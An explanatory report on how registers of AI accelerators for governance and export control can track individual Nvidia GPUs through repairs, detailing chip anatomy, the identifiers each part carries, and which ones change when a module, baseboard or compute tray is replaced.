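# Identity of an AI accelerator after board swaps and component replacement

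## What is an AI chip made of, and what does a serialized inventory record?

An AI accelerator is a processor for the calculations that train and run AI systems. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs most of those. Several proposals for governing AI would have owners list each accelerator under its own number, so that an inspector can later check that every one is still there. But accelerators break, and technicians usually repair them by swapping a part. The identity problem is to decide when a repaired accelerator is still the one on the list.

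Suppose an inventory lists a server with eight accelerators. The server's baseboard, the large board that holds and connects all eight, fails, and a technician replaces it. When an inspector checks the server some weeks later, its serial numbers no longer match the inventory. The inspector can't tell from the mismatch alone whether all eight accelerators left the building or none did.

Whether replacing a baseboard also replaces the GPUs depends on the server. For a machine with Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, Dell tells technicians to leave all the GPUs on the old baseboard, because the replacement arrives with eight new ones attached. For a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs, Lenovo's *Remove the GPU baseboard* has the technician take off all the GPUs before lifting out the board, then save a small management card from it for use on the new one. The companion page, *Install the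 GPU baseboard*, ends with the same GPUs going back on. The work order might well read "baseboard replaced" in both cases, although eight accelerators left the server in the first and none in the second. A repair can also remove a single GPU. When one H100 (the generation after the A100) fails, Dell has the technician lift it off the baseboard and leave the other seven in place.

### From the die to the rack

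People use "chip" for several things that sit inside one another, which is much of the reason a chip's identity is hard to define. The innermost is the die, a single piece of processed silicon. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, has one compute die per GPU. The B300, from the later Blackwell Ultra generation, has two, joined by a very fast link. According to Nvidia, the pair functions as a single accelerator, so a programmer sees one GPU.

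The memory stacks sit next to the compute dies. A B300 has eight stacks of twelve memory dies each, for a total of 288 gigabytes. The compute dies and the stacks share a substrate, and the whole assembly is called the package. One B300 package contains two compute dies and close to a hundred memory dies, which come from different production lines and often different companies.

A module is the small board that carries one package and plugs into a socket. In practice, it comes with its heat sink attached. Lenovo's *Remove a GPU* treats the two as one part and forbids technicians from separating them. An inspector who opens a server therefore sees a row of heat sinks, with the packages and dies hidden underneath.

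The modules plug into the baseboard, which in these servers has eight sockets and carries the switch chips that the GPUs use to exchange data. A socket can also have more than one number. The first socket on Lenovo's B300 baseboard is slot 13 in the server's management software, and the second is slot 16. If a technician removes eight modules and puts them back in a different order, a list that identifies accelerators by position will be wrong even though all eight are still there. The baseboard slides into the server, whose main board, called the system board, holds the central processors and the management controller.

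Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, the GB300 NVL72, holds its GPUs in flat, slide-out compute trays instead of on eight-socket baseboards. The version that Lenovo sells has 18 of these trays, each with two boards, and each board has one central processor and two GPUs. Each tray is nearly a complete server, with its own management controller and drives. Nine more trays hold only switches, and a backplane of copper cables connects every GPU in the rack to every switch tray. Nvidia's *Appendix B* also gives 18 trays of four GPUs per rack, and a total of 144 trays and 576 GPUs for a group of eight racks.

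| | Eight-GPU server (B300) | 72-GPU rack (GB300 NVL72) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 16 | 144 |
| Memory stacks | 64 | 576 |
| Packages, each one accelerator | 8 | 72 |
| Boards that hold them | 1 baseboard | 36 boards |
| Trays | none | 18 |

The layout also affects how much hardware a repair removes. A customer who swaps a whole tray moves four accelerators and two central processors at once, whichever part was faulty. Lenovo recommends that customers who want next-day service keep spare trays on site, at about 2% of the order. An order of 50 racks has 900 compute trays, and 2% of that is 18 trays. If the spares come with their GPUs fitted, they hold 72 accelerators, as many as a whole rack, and a survey of running machines would miss them.

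### What the inventory is for

A serialized inventory lists each accelerator separately, under its own identifier. An ordinary stock count would record only that a hall holds, say, 1,000 B300s.

People are interested in listing chips because chips are physical objects. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that verifiable controls are easier to put on computing hardware than on data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. An agreement that limits AI training can therefore rest partly on knowing where the hardware is. One of the building blocks in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is a registry of who owns which chips and where the chips are, which owners must update at every sale. The paper rates this as highly feasible within a year. In another, inspectors visit data centers, count the chips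 and set up cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave.

Inspectors need identifiers because a count alone can miss accelerators that are counted twice. Suppose an owner declares 1,000 accelerators at each of two sites but has only 1,500 in total. An inspector visits the first site on Monday and the second on Thursday, and on Tuesday night the owner moves 500 accelerators from the first to the second. Both counts match the declaration. But if the inspector recorded serial numbers on Monday, 500 of them will appear again on Thursday.

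The fullest draft of such an agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. It would have each country submit a register of its larger chip clusters, with the location, type and quantity of the chips and their "serial or other unique identifiers where available". Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The register would give a total, show when chips are missing, and let inspectors follow a chip from one place to another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) extends this tracking to the chip's whole life, from fabrication to data center to destruction.

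Export regulators have a more immediate reason. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into the country in 2024 and 2025 alone. A regulator who has licensed a sale to a company in Southeast Asia wants to know, a year later, whether the chips are still there. On-site inspection works but takes a lot of labor, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends reserving it for high-risk exports. An inspector who gets only one visit needs a list that makes it possible to determine during that visit whether the licensed chips are still there.

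In a criminal case from March 2026, described in the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted servers to China and filled a warehouse with non-working replicas in their place. Before a Commerce Department inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers on the boxes and the replicas. The allegations concern server serial numbers, but they are also relevant to accelerators because a register that records only server labels can appear correct even when the GPUs are missing.

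Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI*, an early statement of the registry idea, compared chips to cars and fissile material and called tracking such objects "not a difficult technical problem". That seems about right for an object that passes whole from one owner to the next. The registry it described would also have tracked damaged and retired chips. A damaged chip that returns to service with some of its parts changed is harder to track, because the registry needs a rule for deciding whether it is still the same chip.

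### Three meanings of "the same chip"

"The same chip" can mean the same physical silicon. Whether the dies are the same is a question of fact that rules and paperwork can't change, though finding out may take some work. The B300 repair leaves the same silicon in the server, while the A100 repair replaces all of it.

A second meaning is the same accountable unit, the item that an owner must answer for and produce when an inspector asks for it. What counts as one unit is a matter of convention, and Nvidia has changed its own convention twice. In March 2025, HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU* reported chief executive Jensen Huang's announcement that the company would name its next rack by the number of dies instead of packages. The rack would be called the NVL144, although it had no more packages than the NVL72 before it. By 2026 the company had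 gone back to counting packages, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration*, and it now sells the rack as the Vera Rubin NVL72. An inventory that took its unit from the product name would have doubled and then halved even though the hardware had not changed. Software can also multiply units, since an administrator can partition one Blackwell Ultra GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own share of the memory. The steadiest unit is the whole accelerator, as the maker's software counts it before any partitioning. Using that unit fixes how many entries a server should have, but not which entry a repaired accelerator belongs to.

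The last meaning is the same computing capacity. A user who rents the A100 server gets eight working A100s before and after the repair, and has no reason to care that they are different ones. Some rules also depend on capacity. Scher and colleagues set their threshold for monitoring at 16 "H100-equivalents", a measure of how many operations per second a set of chips can perform. On Nvidia's figures for one common number format (dense FP8), a Blackwell Ultra GPU such as the B300 is 2.5 times as fast as a Hopper GPU such as the H100. An owner who replaced a server of eight H100s with one of eight B300s would still have eight units, but would go from 8 H100-equivalents to 20 and cross the threshold.

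A burnt-out GPU is the same silicon as before but has no computing capacity. It also remains an accountable unit under the draft by Scher and colleagues, because broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. This is a sensible precaution, since an owner who wanted to sell a working chip could easily claim it was broken.

### Two ways for the list to go wrong

A register that mixes up these meanings will either count one chip twice or keep an entry for a chip that is no longer there.

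Suppose the register identifies accelerators by the baseboard they sit on, and a technician carries out the B300 repair. The clerk enters eight accelerators under the new baseboard's number, but the eight old entries stay open because nobody has certified that anything was destroyed. The register now lists sixteen accelerators when there are only eight, so eight will seem to be missing at the next inspection.

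If the inventory identifies accelerators by server, the A100 repair leaves it unchanged, because the server keeps its number. An inspector finds eight entries and eight accelerators, so nothing looks wrong. Meanwhile, the old baseboard is at a repair depot or somewhere else, with eight GPUs still on it. If the fault was in the board, all eight may still work, but their only entries now refer to the replacement chips.

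This second error is the more dangerous for anyone trying to stop diversion, because the totals match and inspectors have no reason to look further. Double entries show up as a discrepancy, but they do damage more slowly. Once inspectors have traced a few dozen "missing" accelerators to records that weren't cleared after repairs, an owner who has actually sold eight can plausibly offer the same explanation.

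The same accelerator can also cause both errors. Suppose a refurbisher repairs one of the old A100s and sells it, the buyer registers it as a new acquisition, and the first site never closes its entry. The register now counts that chip twice, and the first site has an entry for a chip it no longer holds. Someone could tell that the two entries refer to the same chip only if a number on the accelerator stayed the same through the repair and both clerks recorded it.

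## Which identifiers does an accelerator carry, and where are they stored?

An accelerator carries more than a dozen numbers, and someone registering it could mistake almost any of them for its identity. Some identify a piece of silicon, and others identify a board, a product type or the socket the accelerator currently sits in. Whether a number can stay with an accelerator through a repair depends mostly on which physical part stores it.

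People usually read an Nvidia GPU's identifiers with nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that works through the driver (the software the operating system uses to control the GPU). Nvidia's manual for the tool defines every field it prints, and these definitions are the closest thing to an official account of what each identifier means.

The tool can miss accelerators that are in the server. It needs a loaded driver and a GPU that responds, and it has an error code for a GPU that has "fallen off the bus", meaning that the server can no longer reach it. A broken accelerator may therefore be missing from the printout, although it would still be an accountable unit under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The tool also has separate commands for listing ordinary and excluded GPUs, so an inspector who runs only the first could miss the excluded ones.

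### Numbers in the silicon

The electronic chip ID (ECID) identifies a single die. The factory writes it by blowing tiny on-chip fuses during wafer test, before the die is cut from its wafer. An ECID typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's coordinates on that wafer, according to nacicankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. Every die therefore gets a different ID, as long as lot numbers don't repeat.

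Manufacturers have used such numbers mainly against counterfeiters. *Quantifiable Assurance* (2022), a paper on hardware security, describes the ECID as a tag for tracking a chip through the whole supply chain. A buyer can use it to catch remarked chips, which a dealer has relabeled as something else, because the ECID still identifies the original chip when the printing on the package is false.

A blown fuse can't be restored, which limits how a forger can alter an ECID. Suppose four of its bits read 0110, where a 1 stands for a blown fuse. Someone with electrical access might turn them into 0111 or 1110, but not into 0010, which would require repairing a fuse. To pass one chip off as another, a forger therefore needs a target whose ID has a 1 wherever the original chip's ID does. For two random 64-bit numbers, the chance of this is (3/4)^64, or about one in 100 million. Real ECIDs aren't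 random, so the figure is only a rough guide.

nacicankaya explains that to write an arbitrary new number into a chip's fuses, an attacker would have to strip the package from the die and rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam. This is slow for one chip and very hard to do to thousands. Making a chip unrecognizable would be much easier. If the fuses are still programmable after the chip leaves the factory, blowing one more would stop the chip from matching its record.

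An inspector reads an ECID through the chip's JTAG test port, a set of four or five pins on the circuit board. The inspector needs a standard adapter but doesn't have to open the chip's package. This method also bypasses the driver, which is useful if the inspector doesn't trust the owner's software.

It is less clear how well this general method would work on a B300 module in a data center. The claim that TSMC's AI chips carry ECIDs, or something equivalent, is nacicankaya's inference. It is reasonable, since the relevant standard dates from 2013 and a foundry needs some such number to trace its manufacturing faults. But the nvidia-smi manual defines no ECID field, and an inspector would probably need Nvidia's help to find the right pins and interpret the result.

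An ECID also identifies a single die rather than a whole accelerator. A B300 has two compute dies, so it would have at least two ECIDs, and more if the memory dies have their own. An inventory that used ECIDs would need a rule for which die's ECID identifies the accelerator.

Nvidia's per-device identifier, or PDI, avoids that problem because it identifies the whole GPU as the software counts it. The manual defines it as a 64-bit value that "provides uniqueness guarantee for the GPU". Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide*, which documents the library that nvidia-smi uses, gives the same size. A program can read the value with a single function call, which Nvidia's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_pdi* describes for Python. An inspector's script could collect the PDIs of a whole data center along with everything else it gathers.

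Nvidia's definitions of the PDI give no storage location. Fuses are the obvious place for a value that must be unique to each GPU and never change, but this is an inference. The nvidia-smi manual lists no command for changing the PDI. Nvidia's definitions also don't explain how a GPU with two compute dies has only one PDI. The PDI might come from one die, in which case the other would not contribute to the accelerator's identity, or Nvidia might assign it to the pair.

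The fuses of recent Nvidia GPUs also hold a private device key, which *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) covers in an analysis of the GPUs' security features. A chip can prove that it has the key without revealing it. The PDI alone has no such protection, because anyone who has seen the number can copy it into a spreadsheet or a fake printout.

### The UUID

Administrators usually tell GPUs apart by the UUID, short for "universally unique identifier". On one older data-center card, it is GPU-49fa3a59-ba1b-eb51-dc8b-9a0254300a38. Nvidia defines the UUID in its manual as a "globally unique immutable alphanumeric identifier of the GPU" and says it doesn't correspond to any physical label on the board. An inspector therefore has to install a spare accelerator in a working machine to read its UUID.

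If a memory chip on the board stored Nvidia's UUID as a separate value, someone might rewrite it or move it to another board. There is no stored copy to rewrite if the driver calculates the UUID from something fixed in the silicon.

The source code of Nvidia's open-source driver describes the UUID as being of "SHA-1 type", so the UUID is probably calculated. SHA-1 is a hash function that turns any input into a random-looking 160-bit result, which is always the same for the same input. The driver appears to apply it to the chip type and the PDI and keep 128 bits of the result as the UUID, but those inputs are unconfirmed.

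The example above is compatible with this. In the internet standard for UUIDs, the first digit of the third group gives the version, and here that digit is "e", which is not a version in use. A hash copied in without setting the version digit would often look like that. So would many other random numbers, so this is weak evidence, and it doesn't show what went into the hash.

If the derivation is right, the UUID and the PDI are two forms of one identity. Recording both in a register would help catch typing errors, since anyone could recompute the UUID from the PDI and compare. It would do little to detect fraud, because a forger who invented a PDI could also calculate the matching UUID. The UUID would also be exactly as durable as the PDI.

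Even if a GPU's UUID is immutable, an inspector sees only what the owner's computer displays. An owner who controls the machine could modify the driver, whose source code is public, or the tool that prints the result, so that the screen shows the UUID of an accelerator in another country.

A missing UUID isn't proof of anything. In *How to get GPU's UUID directly?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one user posted a system file for a consumer card that listed the card's model and position but had question marks in place of its UUID.

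### The board serial number

Most existing paperwork identifies accelerators by serial number. In the on-site inspection of exported chips that IAPS describes, the company would submit an inventory with serial numbers beforehand, and inspectors would check the numbers on a random sample of chips. Serial numbers suit this purpose because they are the only identifiers of individual GPUs that a person can both read from a label and retrieve through software.

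Nvidia's manual calls the serial number immutable and globally unique, and states that it matches the number on the physical board. But it also recommends that users who want consistency identify GPUs by UUID or bus position, because several GPUs on the same board might share a serial number. These statements are compatible if the number is unique to each board rather than to each GPU.

That could matter for the GB300 NVL72, which has two GPUs on each board. If both reported the same serial number, a register of serial numbers would have only 36 entries for a rack's 72 accelerators, and an inspector could not tell which of the two GPUs an entry referred to. The tool prints a field that flags boards with several GPUs, so an inspector can at least tell which boards could have this problem.

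"The board" is also ambiguous in an eight-GPU server, where it could mean the module or the baseboard. Nvidia's *How to Locate the Serial Number of an NVIDIA GPU* (2023) shows that a server can report separate records for the baseboard and for each GPU. A clerk who copies a serial number from such a report has to check which record it came from, because entries under a baseboard's number can lead to double counting after a repair.

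The guide describes several ways to read the number. The simplest is to check the label, which has a bar code and printed digits. On a plug-in card, the label is near the metal bracket at the card's end. A module in an eight-GPU server has no bracket and comes with a large heat sink, so someone would at least have to open the server to look for its label. Checking 1,000 accelerators this way would mean opening 125 servers.

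Reading serial numbers through software is much faster. One nvidia-smi command prints just the serial numbers of all the GPUs in a server. The server's management controller, a small separate computer, may also list them, though some controllers can't report GPU serial numbers. Dell, HPE and Lenovo each have a web page for this in their controller software, and a script can request the same data through a common interface called Redfish.

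The management controller is valuable to an inspector because it can work without the server's operating system. OpenBMC, an open-source project that produces software for these controllers, includes code that lets a controller send an identification query directly to an Nvidia GPU. If an owner tampered only with the driver, the identifier reported by the controller would differ from the one reported by the driver. But the owner usually administers the controller too, so a match is only moderately reassuring.

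Comparing the electronic serial number with the label is a better test against the simplest fraud. Citing the New York smuggling case, IAPS recommends that inspectors look for signs of tampering on labels and check that the equipment works. A replica that can't start up has no electronic serial number to compare. A working GPU with another GPU's sticker would show a number on the screen that doesn't match its label.

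It is less certain how hard it would be to change the electronic copy. Nvidia's manual has no command for changing it, and the word "immutable" suggests that users aren't supposed to be able to. But the manual doesn't give the number's storage location. The number has to be in memory that keeps its contents without power, probably on the board, and a technician with the right tools can rewrite most memory of that kind. "Immutable" is therefore best read as meaning that the number won't change in normal use, not that it is stored in fuses.

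Some GPUs do not report a serial number. In *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, users found that the company's data-center and workstation cards showed one but its consumer GeForce cards showed "N/A". One user suggested that this was because many companies build GeForce cards, and Nvidia would have to coordinate the numbering among them. Another asked how a manufacturer could detect a customer who put a working card's sticker on a dead one and sent it in under warranty, and nobody had a firm answer. These are users' observations, not company policy, but they suggest that a register covering consumer cards could not rely on electronic serial numbers.

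### Part numbers and the infoROM

A part number identifies a design, not an individual unit, though it looks like a serial number and often appears next to one. nvidia-smi prints a part number for the GPU, one for its board and one for the field-replaceable unit, the smallest part that a technician swaps on site. Nvidia describes each as "unique", but every board built to the same specification would have the same board part number, such as 900-21228-3850-100 in a sample record from Nvidia's 2023 guide.

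Part numbers are still worth recording. If a register lists a B300 but the part number belongs to a cheaper model, the inspector has found a substitution without identifying the individual chip. However, part numbers can't distinguish one B300 from another, which is the problem after most repairs.

The infoROM is a small memory on the GPU's board that keeps configuration and status data when the power is off. It contains settings from the company that built the board or server, power management data and a record of memory errors. nvidia-smi shows a version number for each of these sections and one for the whole, and it can run a checksum test for damaged contents. Any number of boards can have the same version numbers, so these don't identify an individual board.

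The infoROM is relevant to identity because it stores a history of the board. One section, which Nvidia calls the black box, records the total time the driver has run on the GPU. Error counts also accumulate over the GPU's lifetime, and nvidia-smi can't reset them on GPUs from the A100's generation onward.

If an inspector records 12,000 operating hours on an accelerator at the start of March, the same board should show between 12,000 and 16,400 at the start of September, about 4,400 hours later. If it shows 300, either the board is a different one or something has happened to the memory that stores the count. A reading within the expected range doesn't prove that the board is the same, because any other accelerator that has run for about as long could show a similar number.

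Unlike a fuse, the infoROM has to be rewritable, because the driver adds to its factory-loaded contents while the GPU is in use. This record belongs to the board, so moving a package to a new board would leave it behind. A mismatch is therefore a reason for an inspector to ask for the repair records, and a match is weak support.

An administrator can also name a GPU, using an nvidia-smi command that attaches a host name of up to 63 characters. An owner could use this to record an inventory number, which would help an inspector, but the owner could change it just as easily.

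### Numbers that describe a position

The remaining numbers identify an accelerator's location. For its rack systems, Nvidia groups several of them under "platform info". The chassis serial number identifies the enclosure. The slot number and tray index both give a position inside it, but only the slot number counts switch trays. The host ID identifies one computer within the slot, and the module ID identifies one GPU within that computer.

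The difference between slot and tray numbers could easily cause mistakes. If the nine switch trays of a GB300 NVL72 came after the tenth compute tray, the next compute tray would be twentieth by slot but eleventh among the compute trays. Two clerks could then correctly record the same four GPUs under different numbers.

An inspector can use these values together to find one socket among thousands, but can't tell from them whether the same accelerator has been in it all along.

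Servers of every type also give each GPU a PCI bus ID, its address on the internal connection to the central processor. Nvidia recommends using it as an alternative to the UUID, and it suits a script that has to find the same GPU after a restart. It doesn't suit a register, because Nvidia also warns that some PCI information may change when someone adds, removes or moves cards. The index that the driver assigns, starting from zero, is even less stable because the order may change between restarts.

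A card's position becomes useful when it is combined with a number that belongs to the hardware. Dell's *How to identify a failed NVIDIA GPU (Slot) with Nvidia-SMI* covers a common case in which a customer's server has ten identical cards, the software reports memory errors on one of them, and nothing looks wrong from the outside. The engineer finds the slot by taking the card's serial number from the nvidia-smi output and searching for it in a hardware report from the server's management controller. The UUID would work too, but Dell considers the serial number easier to search for. An inspector can use the same method to find the physical card for an inventory entry, and a technician can use it to fill in the register after a repair.

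### AMD, Google and Huawei

AMD also uses identifiers that can be traced to the die. It describes a service that lets a customer look up a device's manufacturing record by entering an identifier, typically the Public Serial Number or the Processor Product Identification Number, or by scanning the product's bar code. The record can include the lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. An ECID typically encodes these details itself, but AMD's customers need the company's database to get them from the number.

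The service initially covers AMD's "silicon components", and the company plans to add larger assemblies later. It is unclear whether these silicon components include AMD's AI accelerators. The description also doesn't specify whether the two numbers are stored in fuses or in some other memory, so their resistance to tampering is unknown.

Some of the identifiers in AMD's software cannot distinguish between accelerators of the same model. AMD's *Identifier Queries* includes functions that return a device ID, a revision, a vendor ID and a SKU, which is a code for a version of a product. The device ID identifies a model, not an individual accelerator. A server with eight identical AMD accelerators would return the same four values eight times, so a register built on them could only record how many accelerators of each kind there were.

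It is not established which identifiers Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors carry, which part holds them or whether an outside inspector could read them. A register covering these chips would first need that information from the two companies. Its rules also couldn't be based on the PDI or the UUID, which are Nvidia's own. They would have to require a type of identifier, such as a number fixed in the silicon and unique to each accelerator, and let each maker show which of its identifiers qualifies.

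For Nvidia's GPUs, the identifiers fall into four groups according to what holds them:

| Held in | Identifier | What it names | Who sets it | Can someone change it? | How an inspector reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | ECID (presence on Nvidia's AI chips inferred) | One die | Factory, at wafer test | Extra fuses may spoil it; a chosen new value needs work on the bare die | Test pins on the board |
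| Silicon (probably) | Per-device identifier | One GPU | Nvidia | No documented way | Software |
| Silicon (probably, by calculation) | UUID | One GPU | Driver, apparently from the chip type and per-device identifier | Not in normal use, but altered software could display another | Software |
| Board (probably) | Electronic serial number | One board, which may hold several GPUs | Manufacturer | Not in normal use; resistance to special tools unknown | Software or management controller |
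| Board (probably) | Part numbers | A product design | Manufacturer | Resistance to special tools unknown | Software or management controller |
| Board | infoROM history | Past use of one board | Factory, then driver | Yes, the driver updates it constantly | Software |
| Label | Printed serial number | One board | Manufacturer | Yes, by moving or replacing the sticker | By eye or bar-code scanner |
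| Position | Chassis serial number | The enclosure around the GPU | Manufacturer | Changes if the GPU moves to another enclosure | Software |
| Position | Slot, tray index, host ID, module ID | A place in the enclosure | Platform | Changes if the GPU moves | Software |
| Position | PCI bus ID, driver index | An address in a running server | Server and driver | May change when cards move; the index may change at a restart | Software |

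## Which identifiers change when a module, baseboard or tray is replaced?

A module holds one GPU's dies, its board memory and probably its label, so a technician who removes a module also removes the GPU's ECIDs, per-device identifier, UUID, serial number and operating history. Only a repair to the module itself can separate these from one another. Data center technicians swap whole field-replaceable units rather than repair modules, and each unit can hold one GPU, several GPUs or none.

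### One module

When a technician follows Dell's instructions to replace one failed H100, the new GPU's identifiers replace the old one's in the server. The other seven GPUs keep their identifiers, and the serial numbers of the baseboard and the server don't change. The new GPU usually has the same part number as the failed one because it is normally of the same design.

The position numbers also stay the same. In Lenovo's *Remove the H100/H200 GPU baseboard*, for example, socket 5 is slot 17 in the server's management software and module ID 5 in nvidia-smi, whichever GPU it holds. An inspector would notice the replacement only by comparing the UUID, per-device identifier or serial number with an earlier record.

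Technicians can replace single modules in each recent generation of Nvidia's eight-GPU servers. Dell's *How to replace the GPU Module A100 on a PowerEdge XE9680* (2026) covers the oldest of these generations. Lenovo's *Rear B200 GPU replacement (trained technician only)* restricts the job to Lenovo-certified technicians. Technicians can also replace single AMD accelerators, as Dell's *How to Replace Single AMD MI355X_AC GPU and heatsink in XE9785* (2026) shows. A clerk can record any of these repairs by closing the old module's entry and opening one for its replacement.

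### A baseboard, with or without its GPUs

In Lenovo's H100/H200 procedure, the technician takes the baseboard out of the server and removes its eight GPUs, each held by four screws. The technician then unpacks a new board and installs the GPUs on it one at a time, according to Lenovo's *Install the H100/H200 GPU baseboard*. Lenovo doesn't explicitly say that these are the old GPUs, but there would be little reason to remove all eight otherwise.

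The server therefore keeps all eight sets of GPU identifiers but has a new baseboard serial number. The GPUs may change places, because Lenovo's installation steps don't require the technician to return each one to its old socket. If the technician reinstalled them in random order, on average one of the eight would return to its old socket and the other seven would have new slot numbers and module IDs.

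Replacing a baseboard can also lead to replacing a GPU. Lenovo tells the technician to inspect the connectors on the GPUs and the baseboard, and to replace any damaged part before continuing. If one GPU has a bent connector, the server ends up with seven old GPUs and one new one, and the work order may mention only the baseboard.

Smaller cards can also move from the old baseboard to the new one. In its air-cooled B200 server, Lenovo has the technician reuse the management card (the HMC card) and a network adapter. Any serial number or network address stored on these cards stays the same after the baseboard is replaced. An inspector who mistook the management card's number for the baseboard's would conclude that the original baseboard was still there.

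When the replacement baseboard comes with GPUs attached, as Dell's A100 board does, the baseboard's serial number and all eight sets of GPU identifiers change. The server's serial number, the slot numbers and the module IDs stay the same. The GPUs are replaced along with the baseboard because Dell supplies them as one spare part. Dell's separate procedure for a single A100 shows that the modules are removable, and a different supplier could ship the board without GPUs.

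Inventory labels on the A100 server's heat sinks could mislead someone who inspects it by eye after a board swap. Dell's technician removes fourteen heat sinks, eight from the GPUs and six from the switch chips, before lifting the old board, and apparently puts the same ones on the new board. A label on a GPU's heat sink would then sit on a GPU it doesn't describe. On an H100, the heat sink and the GPU are one part, so the label would leave with the GPU.

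The management card's number could also stay the same when all eight GPUs change, because the procedure in Dell's *How to replace the GPU Base board on a PowerEdge XE9680* (2026) includes removing and reinstalling the card, along with several A100 heat sinks.

The server model isn't enough to tell which kind of repair took place, because Lenovo has two procedures for the same liquid-cooled B200 server. In *Remove the B200 GPU complex*, the technician lifts out the baseboard with its GPUs still attached, and a replacement unit takes its place. *Remove the B200 GPU baseboard* has nearly identical steps until the baseboard is out, but the technician then unscrews the GPUs. Lenovo calls the object that comes out of the server a "GPU complex" in both procedures, and a photograph of two people lifting it could show either repair.

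If an inspector finds ten work orders that read "baseboard replaced", each for a different B200 server, anywhere from zero to 80 accelerators could have left the site. The spare's part number would narrow this down, if the work order gives it. The best evidence would be two lists of each server's UUIDs, one from before the repair and one from after. The lists should have either all eight UUIDs in common or none. Seven in common would suggest that the technician also replaced a damaged GPU.

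### Boards and trays in GB200 and GB300 systems

In its rack systems, Nvidia puts central processors and GPUs on one board, which it calls a superchip. This makes it much harder to remove one GPU. According to Tom's Hardware's *Large scale shipments of Nvidia GB300 servers tipped to start in September*, Nvidia supplies the GB200 board, known internally as Bianca, with the GPUs, the central processor, its memory and the power components already on it.

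Nvidia had planned a more repairable board, Cordelia, for the GB300. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's recent switch to the Bianca compute board from Cordelia* quotes analysts at the bank KeyBanc, who wrote that Cordelia used sockets partly to make servicing easier. They believed Nvidia dropped it because the sockets weakened the signal. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Nvidia had gone back to the Bianca board for the GB300 and that this would rule out replacing individual GPUs.

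The server makers' service documents mostly agree. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* covers every serviceable part of its GB300 rack, including the rails and blank panels. It has an entry for the compute tray but none for a GPU or the board that holds it, so a technician who wants to replace one GPU has to replace the tray. In Dell's GB300 tray, even the CPU memory is soldered down (Dell, 2025).

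Technicians can replace a slightly smaller unit in the GB200 NVL4, a related design for scientific computing. Lenovo's *Parts list* for its version includes the GB200-NVL4 board as a field-replaceable unit but has no separate GPU, and *Replace components in the tray (Trained technician only)* has a procedure for the board but none for a GPU. Each tray has a left and a right board, and *Remove the GB200-NVL4 board* describes lifting out one of them whole. Lenovo numbers the tray's GPUs from 1 to 4, so each board presumably holds two.

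Two other Lenovo documents suggest otherwise. *Install a GPU*, for the same GB200 tray, tells the technician to attach two handles to a numbered GPU and lift it out. But most of the procedure describes removal, and it refers the technician to the supplier's instructions for the installation itself. Lenovo's product guide for the GB300 rack calls the tray's GPUs "SXM7". SXM is Nvidia's name for its socketed modules, so the label could be left over from the Cordelia plan.

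Neither is strong enough evidence to outweigh a parts list that doesn't include a GPU. A technician on site almost certainly can't replace an individual GPU in these systems, although a better-equipped repair depot might be able to.

Replacing one failed GPU in a GB300 rack therefore usually means replacing three working ones too, so four sets of GPU identifiers change. The slot number, tray index, host IDs and module IDs stay the same because the new tray goes into the old position.

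Some software identifiers may stay the same even when the whole tray is replaced. Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* has the technician take out the storage drives before returning a failed tray. In Dell's version of the tray, one of these drives holds the operating system. If the owner puts the old drives into the new tray, an inspector who logs in could see the same host name, user accounts and files as before, even though all four GPUs are different.

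Before a failed tray leaves, the technician drains the coolant, fills the tray with nitrogen, and attaches a tag with the date and time, the technician's name, the gas pressure and the type of coolant. Lenovo doesn't ask for GPU identifiers on this tag. The tray then gets a tamper label and goes onto a pallet that can hold up to four trays, or 16 GPUs. An inspector would need a record from before the repair to know which accelerators were on the pallet. Reading the identifiers at the last minute may not work, because a GPU that has failed badly enough no longer responds to software.

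Finding a fault can involve replacing parts that hold no GPUs. nvidia-smi can check the links between the GPUs in a GB300 tray, but according to Lenovo's *GPU problems*, an "Unknown" result may indicate a fault in a GPU, a switch tray or the cables behind the rack. A technician who suspects the cables will replace a cable cartridge, which leaves every GPU and its identifiers in place. If the fault persists, the technician may then replace the compute tray, which brings four new GPUs.

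Customers who buy a GB200 system directly from Nvidia can replace fewer parts themselves. Nvidia lists only power supplies, their management modules and cache drives, none of which contains a GPU. For anything else, the customer has to contact Nvidia, so Nvidia would normally have a record of the request.

Nvidia's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, uses a "Strata module" that contains the GPU, the central processor and its memory, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. It is unclear whether a technician can remove the GPU from this module. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Nvidia still intended to use Cordelia for the Rubin generation, so individual GPUs may become replaceable again. A register's rules would have to work whether the GPU is replaced on its own or with the whole module.

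| Accelerator | Smallest replaceable unit with a GPU | Larger replaceable units | Service instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Module, 1 GPU | Baseboard with 8 GPUs | Dell |
| H100, H200 | Module, 1 GPU | Baseboard without GPUs | Dell (module), Lenovo (baseboard) |
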